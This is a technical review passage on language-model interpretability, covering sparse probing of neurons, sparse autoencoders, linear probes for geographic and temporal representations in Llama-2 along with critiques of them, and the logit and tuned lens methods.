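The tokens "social" and "security" mean something different together than they do apart, so a model has to recognise the pair. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 such compounds. For each, they collected 2,000 passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else. They found many single neurons that almost perfectly separated the compound passages from the others.

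On ordinary text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to the first part of "International Covenant". But when the researchers ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have thought the neuron was specific to German.

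Three neurons together identify "social security", though no single neuron does. Each of the three fires for the phrase and for many others, but the others differ between neurons. Suppose each neuron contributes 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for a phrase that the other two don't respond to. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. In Pythia 1B, the sum of the three actual activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

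Word pairs suit this scheme because only one pair can end at any given token. The three arrows at 120 degrees cancelled out when all three features were present, and with pairs that cannot happen. Gurnee and colleagues show that any number of mutually exclusive features then fits into two dimensions. Place $n$ arrows of length $\alpha$ evenly around a circle. If feature $i$ is present, the reading for feature $j$ is

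$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha^2 \cos(2\pi |i-j|/n) + b\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reading should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbours, which requires

$$\alpha^2\big(1 - \cos(2\pi/n)\big) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos(2\pi/n)$$

All the other features are then negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. With 12 features, $\alpha^2$ is about 7.5 and $b$ is about −6.5. With 100 features, they are about 507 and −506. Packing in many features therefore requires large input weights and large negative biases, a combination the Pythia models have mainly in the first quarter of their layers. This suggests heavy packing in those layers, but the construction describes how to store features in the residual stream, not how to compute them with neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern could have another cause.

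Neurons could look polysemantic without any superposition if features lay in directions unrelated to the neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in each early layer with the 50 best directions from a random basis. The neurons predicted the compounds better, so they seem to be meaningful units.

The experiment shows directly that neurons in early layers are polysemantic, and that a few of them together can pick out a phrase that none of them picks out alone. It leaves a gap in the case for superposition, because 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer. To fill this gap, the researchers argue that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that, in addition to everything else it has learned. This argument is persuasive, but it is not based on a count of the features in the model.

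### Neurons for French and for Go

Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that the features most likely to have their own neurons were those that apply to a whole passage, such as its language. These features help predict almost every word, so interference from other features would do a lot of harm. To find candidate neurons, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed the averages. An average cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, so they then recorded the activation on every token separately.

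Sparse probing has identified neurons that fire on French text, US patent documents, or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go. One function of these neurons may be to distinguish identical tokens by their context.

Setting such a neuron to zero tests whether the model uses it. Doing so raised prediction error in the matching context and hardly changed it elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the error on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, the increase was 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can therefore detect French very well and still contribute very little to the model's predictions of French text.

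It is also hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in English text. One can treat these as sensible exceptions or conclude that the feature is not quite "French". Random samples of text would also miss a second meaning if it were rare enough.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied one such neuron, which detects German in Pythia 70M. They tracked it through training and looked for others like it. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85, though most stopped doing so soon afterwards. When they fixed each neuron at its average value for English text, most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on prediction, but fixing the best one raised the error on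 German by more than 10%.

Even that neuron was accurate long before removing it had much effect. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but removing it at checkpoint 20 raised the error by only 0.4%. The effect grew to over 10% by checkpoint 100. Ravichander and colleagues had shown that whole networks can carry information they do not need, and this result shows that individual neurons can too.

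Quirke and colleagues also found that the German neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens. It has an indirect effect through later neurons that detect a German phrase and complete it, but only if the German neuron has fired. To separate the two effects, they removed the neuron but restored the later layers' original activations, which leaves only the direct effect. Removing the neuron more than doubled the prediction error on 189 three-token German sequences, which they had selected for a large indirect effect. Early in training, the model could already complete these sequences without the neuron.

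Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, but removing individual neurons barely affected the model's answers to questions about those facts. Either an earlier layer had already retrieved the fact or other neurons could compensate for the removed one.

### What changes with scale

Gurnee and colleagues measured how sparsely a model represents a feature by reducing $k$, the number of neurons the probe could use, from 256 to 1 and tracking how fast the F1 score fell. On average, the score fell less in larger models, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech and compound words, sparsity hardly changed with model size. The smallest models represented some of the simplest text features, such as capitalisation, more sparsely than larger models did.

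They suggest two causes with opposite effects on sparsity. Larger models can dedicate neurons to rarer features, which raises sparsity. They can also split one broad neuron into several narrow ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons instead of one, so measured sparsity falls even though the neurons have become more specific. This makes a rise or fall in $k$ hard to interpret without inspecting the neurons.

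The study tested only yes-or-no features, in models from one family trained on the same data. Gurnee and Tegmark later studied neurons that track a quantity, such as latitude or a date.

### How a good score can mislead

If one neuron predicts a feature badly but three together predict it well, the feature could equally be in superposition or be made of parts. For example, "athlete" could be the union of a football neuron, a baseball neuron and so on. Researchers can check this, because only one of those neurons would fire for each athlete. "Living female soccer player" is harder to check, because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" would all fire together, as neurons in superposition do. The athlete neurons turned out to respond to anything about their sport, except the ice hockey neuron, which seems to respond to text about Canada.

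A second problem comes from the choice of negative examples. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles explained less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 tokens of running text belongs to a title, two belong to headings, and the neuron fires on all three. A test set with 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 random non-title tokens would contain about six heading tokens, so precision would be over 99%, even though two-thirds of the neuron's activations in running text would be on headings.

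Sparse probes also miss duplicates, because when two neurons carry the same information, the sparsest probe uses only one. A search with $k = 1$ may therefore find only one of several neurons for French. Finding any others requires excluding each neuron found and searching again.

Some properties could not be narrowed to a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. They think the probe had picked up some general sign of an unexpected continuation rather than a representation of falsehood.

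### Neurons or learned directions?

Polysemantic neurons led many researchers to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where $g$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Training then makes it rebuild $h$ from the few that remain. Each entry of $f$, called a latent, corresponds to one direction in the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared 100 random latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly easier to interpret. When they looked up the neuron that correlated best with a given latent, the two had almost nothing in common.

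If latents are closer to the concepts a model represents, they should make good probe inputs, especially when data are scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They picked 16 or 128 latents by mean difference, the method of neuron search that takes the least compute, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw hidden states. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the score on fresh test data. This guards against trying many SAEs and reporting one that scored best by chance.

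With plenty of data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95, or with up to half the labels flipped. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", one of the compounds Gurnee and colleagues also used. The best latent scored an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. It did not fire on the French translation at all, which a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden.

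Earlier reports had favoured SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce that result. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a sensible way to pool tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that pooling does not explain every disagreement, since studies also differ in their classifiers, choice of latents and baselines.

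SAEs could do poorly here even if they find the right features. An ordinary probe is trained on labels for the property in question, while an SAE has to learn that property without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, and the best SAE reached about 0.88, so the SAE misses information that a linear probe can read. Other sparse coding methods can do better. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a method that searches for a new sparse code for each activation beat the SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B and the ordinary probe on six, though its average lead over the ordinary probe was only 0.2 percentage points.

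None of these comparisons is between latents and neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on circuits made neurons look worse than they are because it used the MLP's output, where $W_2$ has already mixed the neurons together. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations before $W_2$ made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which makes neurons about as sparse a basis as SAE latents. The results were similar in two Gemma-2 models.

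The neurons can be hard to understand even when there are few of them. In one version of the task, one of the 500 highest-scoring neurons activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that neurons and learned features overlap. A transcoder resembles an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In the late layers of 13 public transcoders, many of the learned features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the late-layer dictionary but 58% to 83% of its activations.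 They also reappeared more consistently than other features when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. This may partly explain why Templeton and colleagues saw so little resemblance, because a random sample of features gives a rare one the same weight as one that fires constantly. The two studies also examined different kinds of dictionary. Neurons compare well with transcoder features only at their strongest activations, and at weaker ones they are clearly more polysemantic.

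Shabalin and Piotrowski then ran the same 113 probing tasks. Neurons matched or beat the transcoder in all eight comparisons, and the tasks where they consistently lost were Gurnee and colleagues' compound words. On a larger set of 1,500 two-word phrases, probes on neurons still averaged an AUROC of 0.988, but that score overstates how specific the neurons are to those phrases. The text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. (In one newer model, which divides its MLPs into many specialised blocks and so has far more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.) The division that Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 has held up well: common, general features often have their own neurons in later layers, while specific phrases are spread over several.

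Phrases like these could be represented by a group of neurons, rather than by one neuron or a direction unrelated to individual neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds each feature from a group of neurons whose contributions add up, much as three neurons do for "social security". The resulting features were about as interpretable as SAE latents and better at steering the model's output. Groups can also share neurons, which would explain why one neuron takes part in several features.

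## Probing for places and dates

Most of the probes described so far sort hidden states into classes, such as singular and plural. Probes for latitude and longitude predict numbers instead, and their predictions for thousands of places form a map that can be checked against an atlas. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew such maps from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They concluded that large language models have the basic ingredients of a "world model", meaning an internal model of the things that text is about. Critics answer that neighbouring places appear in text with similar words, and that a probe can turn those similarities into a map by itself.

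### From names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names and headlines with known locations or dates. The location datasets cover the world, the United States and New York City. The dates are years of death for historical figures, release dates for songs, films and books, and publication dates for New York Times headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name or headline through the model and saved the hidden state of its last token at every layer.

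For each layer, they put the hidden states in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates or dates in the rows of $Y$, and fitted a ridge regression:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which matters because a hidden state in these models has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, enough for an unrestrained probe to fit noise. Cross-validation on the training names sets $\lambda$. The score on new names is

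$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. For Llama-2-70B, 60% of the way through its layers, the results were:

| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
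| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 neurons, scored at most slightly higher than the linear probe, and it scored lower on New York. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and the Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, probably because they were trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount.

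### A map made only of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the most serious objection to their map themselves. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$. A probe could then compute

$$\widehat{\text{latitude}} = \sum_c \text{lat}_c \, (u_c^\top h)$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the country's average latitude. Take three countries, France at 46°, Kenya at 0° and Argentina at −35°. For "Paris" the three projections are 1, 0 and 0, so the probe predicts 46°, and the true value is 49°. For "Marseille" it also predicts 46°, and the true value is 43°. Both answers look good on a world map. But the model in this example has no idea that France is north of Kenya. The numbers 46, 0 and −35 are in the probe, which got them from its training labels.

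A high R² cannot rule this out. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, took nearly the same test places and predicted each one's position as the average position of its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than any probe on Llama-2 has scored.

To test the idea, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. If countries were all the model had, no training example would activate the missing country's direction, and the probe would put every place in that country at the same default spot. They measured proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself. Random predictions score 0.5. They did the same for states, boroughs and periods of time, with these results for Llama-2-70B:

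| Dataset | What they left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for an unseen country more than doubles but stays well below 0.5. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. (The comparison with 0.5 is a little generous, since a default spot near the middle of the data would often beat a random guess.)

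The researchers acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. If Norway were left out of the probe's training data, a direction for "Scandinavia" learned from Sweden and Denmark would still shift the predicted locations of Norwegian places north. In New York, the error for an unseen borough is close to random, so the probe finds little beyond the borough. The tiny increase in error for unseen centuries is less impressive than it looks, because the training data usually includes the centuries on either side.

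Gurnee and Tegmark also restricted the probe to the hidden states' principal components, the directions along which they vary most. With only a few components, the probe got the order of places and dates roughly right, but it needed many more to get the values right. They read this as more evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly, since only a prominent feature would be in the top dozen components. This result doesn't count against the country hypothesis, though, because country membership is prominent too. Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the hidden states for places.

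In the best test of the country hypothesis so far, Barenholtz then removed everything in Llama-2-7B's hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, and R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less. A new probe on what remained still ordered places within their own countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So the country hypothesis explains nearly all of the score, but the model also represents some information about where places are within a country.

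### Neurons for space and time

These probing results don't show that the model uses its representations of place and date. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found some that individually track location or date across cities, lakes and buildings. Unlike the neurons for yes-or-no features that sparse probing had already found, these neurons respond to a quantity.

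The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values, and for a famous song, film and book, this alone changed the decade the model predicted.

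They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. Without one of the space neurons, the worst-affected predictions were mostly of the word "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Without the other, they were mostly of codes for types of climate. For the neuron that shifts decades, two of the ten worst-affected predictions were digits of a year, and the other eight were parts of titles and names, such as the next word of an album title. This neuron may therefore respond to the popular culture of a period as much as to the date.

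Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. That is reasonable for dates, although they tested only three prompts. It is too strong for places, because they never changed a space neuron to see whether the model would place a city somewhere else.

### What word associations can do

Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures, but used static word vectors such as GloVe's, which summarize in 300 numbers the words that occur near a given word. The vector for a name is the average of the vectors for its words, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. An article's vector is also static, but it belongs to one particular place or person, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have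 different vectors.

The results below are for the test items that have an article vector. The correlations measure how well each probe orders places within a country, or people within a century.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
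| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

GloVe vectors account for about half the variance in location with no computation beyond an average. This is partly because the vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

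The article vectors do about as well as Pythia-2.8B on R² for places, and about as well as Llama-2-7B for years of death. Barenholtz says they match Pythia on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can lower it a lot even if most predictions are accurate. The article vectors also have an advantage, as he points out, because they come with the identity of each place, which in the language model must be inferred from the name, and because they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

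A fairer test of what the layers contribute averages Llama-2-7B's own input vectors over the tokens of each name. This gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude on a slightly larger set of places, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24. Reducing the layer-24 states to 300 components lowers R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the larger number of dimensions does not explain the difference. The layers clearly improve the predictions a great deal. According to Barenholtz, most of the improvement comes from finding the right country or century, which better word associations would also help with.

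When he left out whole continents, every representation failed. Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error was 152.5 degrees with the Americas left out. If the hidden states contained one flat map and the probe only had to learn the conversion to degrees, four continents should have been enough to locate the fifth. The language models did better with time: when he left out whole periods, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero.

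### Why co-occurrence produces a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts would contain a map at all. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other in text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. They start from the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

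which is positive if two words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. Earlier work had shown that a standard method of training word vectors, word2vec, in effect finds the main eigenvectors of this matrix, the patterns that account for most of it. Anyone who knows those eigenvectors therefore knows how the word vectors are arranged.

The theory then makes an assumption about what people write. For words that belong on a common scale, such as months, years or places, the excess over chance depends only on how far apart they are:

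$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\, C\big(|x_i - x_j|\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ on the scale. For example, December occurs with January as often as June does with July, once we allow for how common each word is. For months, every row of $M$ is then the same as the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. If $C$ falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the top two components are one sine and one cosine with a period of a year. Plotting the months on those two components gives a circle. Years and places don't wrap around, but their main components are still slow waves.

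The last step is to get from waves to coordinates. A linear probe can add waves together, and enough of them make a straight line. Between −1 and 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \cdots\Big)$$

One wave accounts for 61% of the variance in $x$, three for 83% and ten for 94%. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.94 with ten directions, none of which is a coordinate. This may also explain the failure on unseen continents, because a sum of waves that fits a straight line where there are data need not follow that line elsewhere.

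The predictions fit word vectors trained on Wikipedia very well, and they also fit the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. In the word vectors, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry. The evidence on geography is much weaker because it covers only the 48 contiguous US states, the match is qualitative, and the researchers chose the two parameters of $C$ by eye.

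They also erased the information about how often months occur together, and the circle of months still appeared. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The geometry therefore comes from a large part of the vocabulary rather than a few memorised pairs, and ultimately from the seasons, which affect what people write about.

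### Does longitude form a circle?

Longitude wraps around too, because 180° east and 180° west are the same line. A model with a flat map would have a break there, unlike a model with something like a globe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this break in the output of a Google embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. They found a direction without training a probe, by subtracting the vectors of a few example places at one end of a range from those at the other end. They then ranked cities by how closely their vectors matched that direction.

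They took populated places with more than 2.5 million Wikipedia page views, divided them into three eastward arcs, and scored the ranking in each by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The score was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo. The arc from Tokyo to Manhattan, which crosses the break at the date line, had the best ranking, with a τ of 0.848, or about 92% of pairs in the right order.

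Feuerstein and colleagues say the model may be capturing a circle, but that is hard to establish with this design. The input for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so a direction that separates Asian from American countries would be enough to order most pairs on the Pacific arc. Vectors for three regions can also have a good direction between each pair without lying on a circle. A better test would be a probe that predicts the sine and cosine of longitude from hidden states, with some countries left out of training.

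### What would make it a world model?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns a state of the world $w$ into text, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the text into a hidden state. The hidden state contains a world model if

$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

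holds at least approximately, where $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world, such as a place's coordinates, and $g$ is a simple function, such as a linear probe. This is a weak requirement, so they add three conditions. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can get $\varphi(w)$ straight from the input, and "emergent" if none can get it from the output. It is "causal" if its value determines some aspect of what the network produces.

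Llama-2's hidden states meet the basic definition, at least for places from familiar countries. Whether the map is learned is harder to say. Li and colleagues use Gurnee and Tegmark's result as an example that needs more work, because co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz's comparison of 0.53 and 0.60 with 0.88 shows that the layers learned a good deal if the input is taken to be the tokens of the name, but if it is taken to be the statistics of the whole training corpus, much of the map was already in the input. None of the studies above tests whether the map is emergent, which would require trying to predict coordinates from the model's next-token probabilities.

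Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a map-like pattern represents the world only if the system exploits the pattern to succeed at some task. This causal condition matters most for a claim about mechanism. Map-like patterns are easy to find, and they may be coincidences or mirror the structure of text, which in turn mirrors geography. A first test would be to change a model's hidden states along the probe's latitude and longitude directions and see whether it names the wrong country. But those directions mostly carry country membership, so a model that represented only countries might make the same error. A more specific test would be to shift the hidden states for a French town steadily eastwards. If the model uses a map, it should place the town in Germany before Poland.

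Defenders of the map can accept nearly all of the critics' numbers, because a model can have a map even if the map's geometry comes from text statistics. Karkada and colleagues themselves think that models use this geometry when they compute. Gurnee and Tegmark also claimed less than a full world model. They suggested that the model describes each place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, which would fit strong results for countries and weaker ones within them. Their US dataset, which Barenholtz did not analyse, covers a single country, so knowing the country cannot explain the R² of 0.799 for Llama-2-7B or 0.864 for Llama-2-70B, though knowing the state could explain much of both.

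This is a good reply to the charge that the model has learned only "superficial statistics", but it also makes the claim harder to test. A mesh of reference points at several scales is similar to the hierarchy of regions that Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out. Barenholtz claims only that decoding cannot settle whether language models have world models, not that they lack them. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and newer models may well do better. Models may also gain from getting the geometry directly. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds continuous location codes to a model's input and reports signs of more spatially organised hidden states.

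Barenholtz suggests testing places whose locations differ from what their names and the surrounding words would imply. Made-up scenes come close to this, because no corpus records where their objects are. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model prompts such as "The cup is above the table". They then added a direction for a different relation to the hidden state and asked where the object was. The answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases, including every case for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% for "behind". They added the direction at the last token, just before the model answered, so it may simply have made the word for the new relation more likely. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), similar interventions had their largest effect in the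 middle layers, where more of the later layers can still use the altered information.

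## Reading each layer's prediction with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Unlike a probe, which can only find properties that somebody has thought to label, a lens needs no labels because it decodes hidden states into the model's own vocabulary. For example, it can turn the hidden state at "cabinet" halfway through the model into a probability for every possible next token, without running the remaining layers. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of predictions that usually moves towards the model's final output. A lens can produce a plausible series even if the model never formed the earlier predictions, so the series may not show how the model reached its answer, although many researchers read it that way.

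### Setting the later updates to zero

The simplest lens comes from a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. It follows from the fact that each layer only adds to the residual stream. In a model with $L$ layers, the final logits can therefore be written in terms of the hidden state at any layer $l$:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k\big(h^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

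Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, LN is the layer normalisation that comes just before it, and the sum is everything the remaining layers will add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(l)}\big) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

For a choice between two words, such as "are" and "is", the lens's logit difference is a single projection, $(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})^\top \mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})$, where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are the two words' rows of $W_U$. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) uses this form to describe the lens as a series of partial sums. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, which the normalisation rescales at each depth, and the last total is the model's actual logit difference.

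nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer was often among the top few candidates, and the later layers mostly changed their order. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then settled on a comma, which was the model's real (and wrong) prediction.

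The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its hidden states after every layer and undo the rotation at the start of the next without changing its output, but the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and the penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect the lens to work in many models, but not all.

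The lens also shows only part of what a hidden state contains. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked that word low until the last few layers. But at the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually easy to read across many layers, so a late attention head may have copied it from there. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, similarly warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

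### Where the logit lens fails

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-3. Keeping the last layer and zeroing only the ones before it helped a little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that even with this change, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a prediction of the next one, so the lens does not measure the same thing in every model.

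Even where the lens gives plausible words, it can systematically favour some of them over others. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the model's final probability for each token over a large sample of text, and did the same for the lens. Call the averages $\bar p(t)$ and $\bar q_l(t)$. The bias at layer $l$ is the KL divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_l) = \sum_t \bar p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(t)}{\bar q_l(t)}$$

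The logit lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. This means the lens's average probability for the tokens the model favours was too low by a typical factor of 16 to 32. The same measure is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size.

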